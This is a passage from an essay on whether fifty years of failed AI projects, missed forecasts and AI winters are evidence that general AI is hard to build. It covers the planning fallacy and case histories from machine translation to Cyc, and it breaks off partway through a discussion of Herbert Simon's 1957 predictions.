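# Fifty years of failed AI projects as evidence about the difficulty of general AI

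## The argument and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in 1956, at a summer conference at Dartmouth College whose organizers conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. A computer system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some of the field's founders expected to see one within a few decades. By the mid-2000s nobody had built one, and many less ambitious projects had also fallen short of what their leaders had promised. Historians, philosophers and forecasters have used that record as evidence about how hard AGI is to build, and about how far to trust people who say it is near.

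The strongest form of the argument rests on the record of past failures and does not require finding a flaw in anyone's current plans. The researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were able people with money, working programs and reasons for optimism that looked good at the time, and they were wrong by decades. Later researchers, with other methods and faster machines, also promised more than they delivered. A single failure may be the fault of the approach, but when several approaches fail in turn, the difficulty of the problem is a more likely explanation. Researchers who have money, working programs and good reasons today are in much the same position as their predecessors, and an outsider who cannot judge those reasons can still use the past failures as evidence.

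### Who makes the argument

The science writer John Horgan came to this argument partly through an interview. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (2020), he recalls editing a 1984 magazine article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. Enthusiasm and funding for AI fell not long afterward. When Horgan asked him about the predictions in 1998, Hayes-Roth conceded that AI had not lived up to expectations. He explained that minds are very complicated and that an algorithm for one specialized task, such as chess, does not adapt easily to another.

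Horgan saw the same inflated claims in 2020. He cites a review that found only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code, and a critic who thought a Google paper on breast cancer diagnosis was closer to an advertisement than to science. He thought general intelligence remained elusive and predicted that machines would never match human intelligence, a prediction he called "my guess, and my hope". That description is fair, because a record of failures can support predicting a long delay but hardly supports predicting that general AI will never arrive.

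The business scholars Jeffrey Funk and Gary Smith wrote a fuller version, *Why A.I. Moonshots Miss*, for Slate in May 2021, and The Wire Science reprinted it. They open with early promises, including a 1954 prediction that translation programs would be perfect within three to five years. They use "moonshot" to mean a wildly ambitious effort with little chance of a quick payoff, and they call a computer that surpasses the human brain "the moonshot of all moonshots". They argue that most moonshots fail, and cite nuclear fusion, synthetic fuels, supersonic flight and maglev trains. Successful technologies, they say, usually start in a niche and spread as price and performance improve. Transistors were first used in hearing aids and radios, and solar cells in satellites.

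This widens the argument from AI to ambitious engineering in general. The examples on the list differ, though, since supersonic airliners flew for years and failed as a business, whereas no fusion reactor has yet supplied a power grid. Funk and Smith also draw a much weaker conclusion than Horgan. They allow that computers may someday rival human intelligence, and they see past failure as a reason to be realistic about AI rather than to give up on it.

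The shortest version of the argument is that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, had encountered this view and checked it against the original sources. He found, among other things, that some of the best-known early predictions are less extravagant in context. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, puts the argument as a question, asking people who worry about AI risk whether they would predict AGI soon if they considered only how the matter looks from outside.

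### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI projects repeatedly failed to reach their stated goals. The evidence here is each project's founding documents, read beside what it delivered.
2. The founders of those projects had been confident. Dated predictions bear on this, provided one reads them in context.
3. The failures have a common cause, the difficulty of general intelligence. Later attempts at the same tasks with better machines bear on this, as do the explanations that participants gave.
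4. Present efforts belong to the same class as the past ones. The evidence is a comparison of methods, resources and results, then and now.
5. So present promises deserve a similar discount. How large a discount is a question for probability theory: how far should a run of failures lower the odds of the next attempt?

Premise 3, the common cause, is the easiest to overlook, but much of the argument depends on it. If the projects failed because general intelligence is very hard, even a forecaster with no history of boasting should expect a long wait. If they failed because the founders were bad at estimating how long their own work would take, the discount applies to the people making promises, and someone with a better forecasting record deserves less of it. If the computers of the day were too weak, the discount should shrink as computers improve. Horgan relies on the difficulty of the problem.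 The view that Muehlhauser tested needs only the history of over-optimism, which makes it easier to defend but less informative about AGI itself.

The argument also needs "general AI" to have a stable meaning, but its meaning has changed. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain that the criteria keep shifting as machines master tasks once thought to require human intellect. They propose defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure this with tests adapted from human psychometrics. The tests cover ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

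*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It objects both to that definition and to the one from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, which requires the ability to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that Hassabis's wording leaves out physical tasks such as walking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a narrower objection, that the well-educated-adult standard does not specify whether performing well in response to prompts is enough.

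A shifting definition of AGI can distort the historical record in either direction. If critics demand more after every success, past projects look like worse failures than they were. Developers who loosen the definition can claim to have achieved AGI without building what the field's founders had in mind.

### Inside view, outside view and the planning fallacy

A *reference class* is a set of similar past cases, and a *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred among them. The *outside view* is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, though some forecasters use the term more loosely. The *inside view* is a forecast based on the details of the case itself: the plan, the team, and the progress so far.

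The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, with a couple of chapters written, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, to think of other teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox's own earlier estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, because he had not yet connected what he knew about other teams with the forecast for his own.

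Using the inside view, the team expected to finish in two years and did not consider failure, while the outside view gave them a 60 percent chance of finishing at all, and seven to ten years if they did. They carried on regardless. The book took eight more years, about four times the team's central estimate, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman warns against reading too much into the close match with Fox's figures, which he calls a fluke. He favors the outside view because, with a properly chosen reference class, it puts the forecast in roughly the right range.

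This error is called the *planning fallacy*. People underestimate the time and cost of a project even when they know that similar projects ran late. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) traces the error to the way a plan can go wrong. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, no late delivery, no freak weather and so on. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. People who think through a plan step by step do not combine these risks well. Kahneman and Tversky found the bias even where underestimates carry a penalty, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain it.

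*Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes the same habit among decision makers in general, who treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios. The founders of AI had plans and early demonstrations but no long record of similar projects to consult, so they would probably have been overconfident whether AGI was extremely hard or only moderately hard. The planning fallacy can therefore explain much of premises 1 and 2 (the missed goals and the confidence) without premise 3.

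It also suggests how to size a discount. Kahneman and Tversky recommend pulling an intuitive estimate toward the average of the reference class, by an amount that depends on how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which gives a rough *r* of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If his impressions were worthless, *r* would be zero and he should predict the average, 4,000, for every book.

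The formula is hard to apply to AGI because no project in those fifty years reached it, so there is no average time to completion. Kahneman and Tversky called such prediction problems "essentially unique" and gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example. For novel products, whose development costs are hard to compare, they suggested predicting a different quantity, such as the percentage by which a project overruns its budget. An analogous approach for AI would be to ask how far projects of every kind fell short of their stated goals. Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledged that nobody had yet tested their procedures systematically.

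### Failed projects, missed forecasts and AI winters

Accounts of AI's history often conflate three different events. A *project failure* occurs when a project falls short of its original stated goal, whatever else it produced. A *missed forecast* is a prediction that did not come true by its stated date. An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply after disappointed expectations.

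A failed project, a missed forecast and a winter can each happen without the other two. A country's only AI laboratory might try to write a program that can translate any novel, without naming a date, and give up after ten years. If its funders like the dictionary software that came out of the work and double its budget, the project has failed without a missed forecast or a winter. If the laboratory never tries translation, but a newspaper columnist writes that machines will translate novels by 2000, there is a missed forecast when no machine does. There is no failed project, and no winter if the funders don't care. In a third case, the laboratory promises a program for scheduling trains and delivers it on time, but its investors had privately hoped for robot servants, so they lose interest in AI and withdraw their money. This is a winter, though the only project met its goal and nobody had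 published a date.

According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn that one was coming. The field was then near the peak of a boom in expert systems, which are symbolic programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began. Some date it to about 1973, when American and British funding fell, while the computer scientist Nils Nilsson describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

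Failed projects, missed forecasts and AI winters differ as evidence for the argument. Failed projects support premise 1 and missed forecasts bear on premise 2, while a winter mostly reflects the mood of funders. Someone who lists a failed project, its leader's prediction about it and the budget cut that followed as three separate pieces of evidence against AI has counted one disappointment three times. Horgan's story about Hayes-Roth contains a prediction with no date beyond "soon", and then a slump, but no particular project that failed.

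### Three conclusions called caution

People who accept the argument usually say that it calls for caution, but they can mean quite different things by that. Suppose a forecaster's median estimate for AGI is 2040, and she gives an 80 percent chance that it will arrive between 2035 and 2045, with 10 percent before that range and 10 percent after it.

*Doubt about early dates* moves the whole forecast later. After reading the history, the forecaster might shift the middle estimate to 2055 and the range to 2045–2075. The chance of AGI before 2035 then falls below the earlier 10 percent.

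*Wider uncertainty in both directions* keeps the middle estimate and widens the range, say to 2030–2080. The chance of AGI before 2035 rises above 10 percent, so a reader who hears only that the forecaster has become "more cautious" cannot tell whether that chance rose or fell. The argument for widening the range is that people's ranges are generally too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98 percent sure of, the true value typically falls outside more than 25 percent of the time, instead of 2 percent. The problem tends to be worse on subjects people know less about.

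*Precaution against harm* is a decision about what to do, and it need not change the forecast. The forecaster might keep 2040 as the date and still want developers to test powerful systems for dangerous behavior before releasing them. Whether that is sensible depends on the date, how bad the harm could be, and what the tests cost. Doubt about dates can also conflict with precaution. Horgan, who doubts that AGI will ever come, suspects that Elon Musk's warnings about superintelligent machines are a way of promoting the technology.

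## The failed projects of the first fifty years

Premise 1 is the claim that AI projects repeatedly failed to reach their stated goals. Nine efforts come up repeatedly as evidence for it, but they differ widely. American machine translation received about $20 million in public money, and a committee checked its results. British AI had no single written target. A speech program that the US Defense Department funded in the 1970s met its target but still appears on lists of failures.

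### Machine translation

On January 7, 1954, in New York, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how it worked. The dictionary held 250 stems and endings, and most of the program's six rules checked a numeric code on a neighboring stem or ending. For example, the Russian root "ugl-" can mean "angle" or "coal", and the program chose "angle" if the next ending was "-a" and "coal" if it was "-ya". Other rules swapped the order of adjacent words. The program did not identify nouns, verbs or clauses, and the sixty or so sample sentences included no questions or negatives.

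Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that electronic translation in important fields might be a reality in "five, perhaps three, years". IBM's Cuthbert Hurd expected a special translating machine on the same schedule, as Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times. According to Hutchins, Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract research money. It eventually brought a first grant of $100,000 in June 1956, most of it from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months, then dropped it and started again with other methods.

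By 1964 the three main sponsors of machine translation research (the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation) wanted advice. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put federal spending on the research at $19.8 million over about a decade. The Defense Department had paid $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The practical goal had been English text that readers could not distinguish from an American scientist's writing.

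The committee defined machine translation as translation without human editing. It found that nobody had come close to achieving this, and wrote that for general scientific text "none is in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a test on physics papers, readers of raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

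Even with somewhat better translations, the program would have been hard to justify, because ALPAC also found no shortage of human translators, and their work was cheaper. The federal government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and one of its own translation services used about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. That service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's machine translations, with human correction, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Editors who compared samples without knowing their origin tended to prefer the human work.

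Hutchins objects that ALPAC compared the smooth sentences of 1954 with the garbled output of ten years later, as though the field had gone backward, when the 1954 program was a demonstration built around its own sample sentences. The objection is fair, but ALPAC's cost and comprehension figures came from working systems and do not depend on that comparison.

The committee wanted the science to continue, and Pierce recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than machine translation had been getting. He also warned that small experiments with "miniature models of language" had proved deceptive. Despite the recommendation, machine translation lost its funding. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on it, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, judges that the field received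 no substantial American funding for some twenty years.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, largely with military research money. They wanted to understand how people solve problems, and to write a program that worked the same way on many kinds of problems. Earlier programs had mixed the method of solution with facts about one task. GPS kept the two separate, so in principle a user could describe a new task and leave the program to work on it.

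The method, which they called means-ends analysis, runs as a loop:

1. Compare the present state with the goal, and pick the most important difference between them.
2. Look in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible now, take it and return to step 1.
4. If something prevents the action, make removing the obstacle a new goal, and start again at step 1 with that goal.

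Newell and his colleagues illustrated means-ends analysis with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his present situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start because the battery is dead, so his next goal is to get a new one. A repair shop has batteries, but he has to tell the shop he needs one. He can do that immediately by telephone. Once the shop replaces the battery, he can drive his son to school.

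A person had to supply the table of actions and the ranking of differences for every new task, which meant that much of the intelligence came from outside the program. The other problem was that the number of possible sequences of actions grew exponentially with the length of the solution. If ten actions are possible at every point and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about 3 million years. If a good table cut the ten actions to three worth trying, the number of sequences would fall to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, and the same computer would finish in about an hour.

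That is an enormous improvement, but it disappears on longer problems. A search that takes an hour for a 20-step problem takes six and a half years for a 30-step one. A computer a thousand times faster lets the search go only about six steps further in the same time. Researchers call this growth the *combinatorial explosion*.

GPS solved the Tower of Hanoi, the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and other small problems, but it never became a general solver of practical problems. Work on the program had ended by 1969, when George Ernst and Newell published a book on its performance across eleven kinds of task. GPS had shown that one method could solve several puzzles, which was part of the aim, and it influenced psychologists for years as a model of human thought.

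### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that learned from examples, whereas GPS followed rules that people had written. The US Navy paid for the work. At a press event in 1958, a simulated version learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of itself, and that a first model would take about a year and cost $100,000. The machine the laboratory built, the Mark I Perceptron, had 400 light sensors and could learn to recognize simple shapes and letters.

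In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. After a wrong output, it adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt showed that this procedure will find correct weights whenever they exist. For some tasks they don't exist, such as outputting "yes" only when two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ.

- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
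- With only the first at 1 the answer must be "yes", so *w*₁ > *t*. In the same way, *w*₂ > *t*.
- Adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*, which is at least *t*. So with both inputs at 1 the perceptron answers "yes", and it should answer "no".

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. For instance, to tell whether a figure is in one piece, a simple perceptron needs units that each examine more of the picture as the picture grows. Networks with extra layers can solve the two-input problem, but at the time nobody had a good way to train them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write, in a textbook Muehlhauser quotes, that money for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing" after *Perceptrons* appeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. His machine had worked on the small patterns he gave it, and the prediction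 of a conscious, walking machine came from the Navy's publicity.

### A speech program that met its target

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent roughly $15 million on its Speech Understanding Research program from 1971 to 1976. The goals were unusually exact. A system had to accept connected speech from cooperative speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted subject, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Several laboratories competed. Carnegie Mellon University's system, Harpy, handled 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5 percent of sentences.

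DARPA nevertheless declined to fund a second five years. Harpy accepted only sentences that fitted a narrow, fixed grammar, and people at the agency had apparently been hoping for something closer to a machine that would take spoken orders from a pilot. The project met its original stated goal but not this larger hope, which DARPA had not written into the specification.

### British AI and the Lighthill report

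Britain's Science Research Council paid for most of the country's university AI research, and applications for funding were rising. Edinburgh, one of the two main centers, was also pressing for an expensive American computer. The Council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months on his survey, which appeared with several replies in what is known as the Lighthill report (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*).

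Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or recognize speech. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the bridge between them, was the building of robots and other general-purpose programs, which was supposed to produce results useful to both A and C. He found some respectable work in A and C, though much less than researchers had hoped for. He judged B a failure and doubted that A and C formed a single field without it.

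Lighthill's general explanation for the failures was the combinatorial explosion. Theorem-proving programs had run into it, and so had speech-recognition programs that learned new voices, which could recognize little more than the ten digits. The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players. General problem-solving programs interested psychologists, but their performance on actual problems had "always been disappointing". The successful programs depended on detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which works out the structure of a chemical from laboratory measurements. He also praised Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table, but he expected the combinatorial explosion to make it fail in any larger world.

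The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that B should stand for basic research. He thought it had its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behavior, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers.

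The published survey has another weakness as evidence for premise 1. Lighthill removed all his specific comments on British research before publication, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular British project missed its goals. The survey did damage the field's standing. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then ended AI support at all but two universities. Confidence among British academics and funders stayed low for almost a decade. Lighthill's forecasts had mixed results. He correctly thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century. He also wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks.

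### The boom of the 1980s

Funding for AI returned because some expert systems paid for themselves. R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation, checked customers' computer orders and worked out which parts had to go together. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig, again as quoted by Muehlhauser. By 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry had grown from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions.

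The general promise was that a company could capture its best specialists' judgment in rules. Many firms found the rules expensive to write and harder to keep up to date, and a system could give absurd answers when a case fell outside its subject. Hardware suppliers suffered first. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, costly computers built to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI. By about 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations ran the same programs well enough, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

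Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981. It ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about 54 billion yen, or $400 million. The plan was to build a new kind of computer, with many processors working in parallel, that would reason by formal logic over large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Engineers delivered prototypes with hundreds of processors and a good deal of software, but no machine that could converse as planned. Companies saw no reason to buy specialized logic machines when ordinary computers were improving so fast. The project ended when its term was up, except for a short follow-on, and the ministry gave the software away.

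DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly to compete with Japan, and had spent about $1 billion on it by 1993. It promised three military systems: a vehicle that could drive itself across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a program to help naval commanders manage a battle. The vehicle followed roads slowly in demonstrations and never became a usable scout. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman argue in their history *Strategic Computing* that much of the trouble arose because the chips, software and applications DARPA funded in parallel were not combined into working machines. New managers cut the AI work in the late 1980s and shifted the program toward high-performance computing in general.

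Cyc, the last of the nine, also began as part of the American response to Japan. In 1984 Douglas Lenat joined a new Texas research consortium of American computer companies to work on what he saw as the basic weakness of expert systems, their lack of common sense. A medical program might look for a disease in a rusty car because its rules didn't include the fact that cars don't get ill. Lenat's team planned to write down such everyday knowledge by hand, as formal statements, until the program had enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

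By the mid-2000s Cyc contained well over a million statements, and the project had spent tens of millions of dollars from companies and the military. It never stopped, and the company Lenat formed to continue it found some paying customers. But people were still entering knowledge by hand, the program had not reached the point where it was supposed to learn on its own, and the first estimate of the effort was far too low.

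### When the winters fell

According to the histories, money and enthusiasm fell sharply at least twice, but the dates given differ, including those for the first winter. Russell and Norvig, in passages that Muehlhauser collects, date the early enthusiasm to 1952–1969 and "a dose of reality" to 1966–1973, so the two periods overlap by three years. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as growing explosively in 1974. By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the early demonstrations had turned out to be only simple ones.

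Much of the disagreement about the AI winters disappears when we look at which groups lost funding. Sponsors withdrew from American machine translation after 1966 and from neural networks around 1969. An American law then pushed DARPA away from basic research and toward military applications, and Britain cut its funding after the Lighthill report. Funding for expert systems was rising during the same decade, which is why Nils Nilsson could remember those years as a boom. The first winter looks more like several local ones that began at different times. The second, which most accounts date from the collapse of the Lisp machine market around 1987, was closer to a general slump.

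Some researchers saw the second AI winter coming. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who headed the MIT laboratory, told *Fortune* that he feared "romantic expectations" followed by great disappointment, "as happened before". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel on the same worry at the main American AI conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, spoke of deep unease among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. The panel also included Roger Schank, B. Chandrasekaran, a reporter from *Science*, and John McDermott, who wrote R1.

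According to *A History of AI*, Drew McDermott then asked the audience to imagine a worst case in which, five years later, the big strategic projects and all the startups had failed. A fair amount of this happened. By 1989 DARPA had turned away from much of Strategic Computing's AI work, and the Lisp machine companies were failing or shrinking. But the Fifth Generation project lasted its full term, and many firms quietly went on using their expert systems. Experienced researchers remembered the 1960s well and gave this warning during the boom, so the field was not entirely blind to its own past.

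### How many of them aimed at general intelligence

A record of missed goals is most relevant to AGI if the goals were related to AGI, so the table lists each project's aim.

| Effort | What its leaders set out to build | Did it aim at general intelligence? | Did it reach its stated goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954–1966 | Usable English versions of foreign technical text | No | No |
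| General Problem Solver, 1957 to late 1960s | One method for many kinds of problem | Yes, for problem solving | In part, on small puzzles |
| Perceptron, 1957 to about 1969 | A brain-like machine that learns to recognize patterns | In part, as a theory of the brain | In part, on simple patterns |
| DARPA speech research, 1971–1976 | 1,000-word speech understanding on a restricted subject | No | Yes |
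| British AI, to 1973 | Many separate projects, some on general-purpose robots | Some of it | No single goal to judge by |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Parallel computers that reason and converse | In part | In part: the machines, not the conversation |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Three military systems and the technology behind them | No | No |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1980s | Profitable programs for narrow tasks, and computers to run them | No | Some did, and many did not |
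| Cyc, from 1984 | A store of common sense from which a program could go on to learn | Yes, as a foundation | No, not by the mid-2000s |

Only GPS and Cyc clearly aimed at general AI, and even they were meant as foundations for it. None of the nine projects had a contract or a plan to deliver a complete human-level machine by a given year. This fits Muehlhauser's conclusion that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, narrow products. Premise 1 therefore holds for ambitious AI projects, several of which clearly missed their goals, but very few cases support it as a claim about attempts to build AGI.

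In a 1964 paper that ALPAC quotes, Victor Yngve, a leading translation researcher, wrote that his field had come up against a "semantic barrier", and that adequate translation would have to wait until a machine could understand what it was translating. If he was right, the translation projects were unintentional tests of general intelligence, and their failure is some evidence of how hard general intelligence is to build. The same could be true of the projects that attempted unrestricted conversation. It is harder to argue this about the Lisp machines, which lost to cheaper computers.

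### The missing denominator

All nine efforts are on the list because somebody remembers them as disappointments, but calculating a base rate also requires counting the successes. Seymour Fox could tell Kahneman that about 40 percent of curriculum teams never finished because he was also thinking of the teams that did. The list doesn't show how many AI projects succeeded. If one generously counted all nine efforts as failures, the failure rate would be 60 percent if six other projects had succeeded and 20 percent if 36 had.

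Some projects did what their builders wanted, including R1, DENDRAL and IBM's Deep Blue. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and judged them by a formula that engineers and chess masters had tuned by hand. Lighthill had described the chess programs of 1972 in much the same terms, as a combination of human judgment and computer speed.

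Counting the successes is difficult because people tend to stop calling a problem AI once a program has solved it. IBM said on its Deep Blue website that the machine did not use artificial intelligence. In 1984 a writer in Fortune, quoted by Muehlhauser, argued that expert systems were no more intelligent than many conventional programs. Lighthill praised an automatic landing system that outperformed human pilots, and he counted it as a success of ordinary control engineering, which he compared favorably with AI. He had some reason to classify it this way, since its makers used classical methods. But if every solved problem stops counting as AI, nearly all the projects still counted will be failures, however well the field is doing.

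Enthusiasts can also skew the count the other way by claiming every useful piece of software as a success for AI. A fair count would classify each project by what its founders called it at the start and judge it against the goal they wrote down then. The speech program would move to the successes, and the perceptron's classification would depend on whether one uses Rosenblatt's account of its goal or the Navy's.

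Even a generous count of successes would change the odds for narrow projects much more than the odds for AGI. R1 configured computer orders, and Deep Blue played chess. According to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes, some of the field's founders had believed that anyone who found the essence of great chess would reach the core of human intellect. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do nothing else, which was evidence against that belief.

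## What early researchers predicted

The best evidence of how confident AI's founders were is what they wrote at the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends judging a forecast by its original text and ignoring the forecaster's later explanations, because people often misremember their failed predictions as correct. The original text also matters for early AI because later writers often repeat the best-known quotations without their context, and Marvin Minsky denied ever saying the most famous one.

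### One summer at Dartmouth

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. These goals were very ambitious. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on "one or more of these problems" in a summer, but they did not promise to solve them all and gave no date for a machine with human abilities.

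"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) conceded that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but it identified the major obstacle as "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

The summer was John McCarthy's idea, and he described it in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 of the $15,000 he had asked for, and the money came in December, after most people had made plans for the next summer. Some invitees never came, and almost all the others came for short stays that did not all overlap. The National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024) calls it a "rolling workshop". McCarthy remembered "no real joint work". The only results from working programs came from Newell, Simon and Shaw, whose program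 proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. Both projects had started before the summer.

McCarthy could name only a few direct results of the workshop. Minsky's suggestion led to an IBM program that proved geometry theorems by 1959, and McCarthy used an idea from Newell, Simon and Shaw in the programming language Lisp. He called this "meager", but thought the workshop had given the field its name and its long-term goal. The results fell modestly short of what the proposal had said, but McCarthy had evidently hoped for more than he wrote down. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, he told a conference in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

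Armstrong and colleagues classify the Dartmouth proposal as a plan, meaning a prediction that certain steps will lead to a certain goal. They think it would have looked like the most reliable forecast available in 1955. Its four authors included the founder of information theory and a designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer, so they knew from experience what computers could do. They had divided the problem into parts and knew that trying every possible answer was inefficient. They had often succeeded by building a simple model of a complicated problem and then improving it. In expecting this to work again, they were making rough use of the outside view, which bases predictions on similar past cases. Computers already did arithmetic that had required skilled people, and there was little reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

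Even so, Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions "very wrong", because nobody had fully accomplished any of the listed tasks by 2014. They think the organizers understood things like language informally, captured a small part of that understanding in a formal model, and assumed that the rest would follow. One warning sign at the time was the IBM 701's memory of 73,728 bits, about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected such a machine to match a brain had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

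The belief that these tasks were easy was "very wrong", but that phrase is too harsh for what the organizers promised. The case still supports the argument from past failure because it shows that experts with a sensible plan can badly misjudge a problem. A sensible plan today is therefore weaker evidence that a project will succeed than it seems.

### Herbert Simon in 1957 and 1960

Simon made bolder claims two years after the proposal, in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. He and Newell published the speech jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They announced that the world already had machines "that think, that learn and that create", and that in "a visible future" these machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had handled. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world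 chess champion and would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value.

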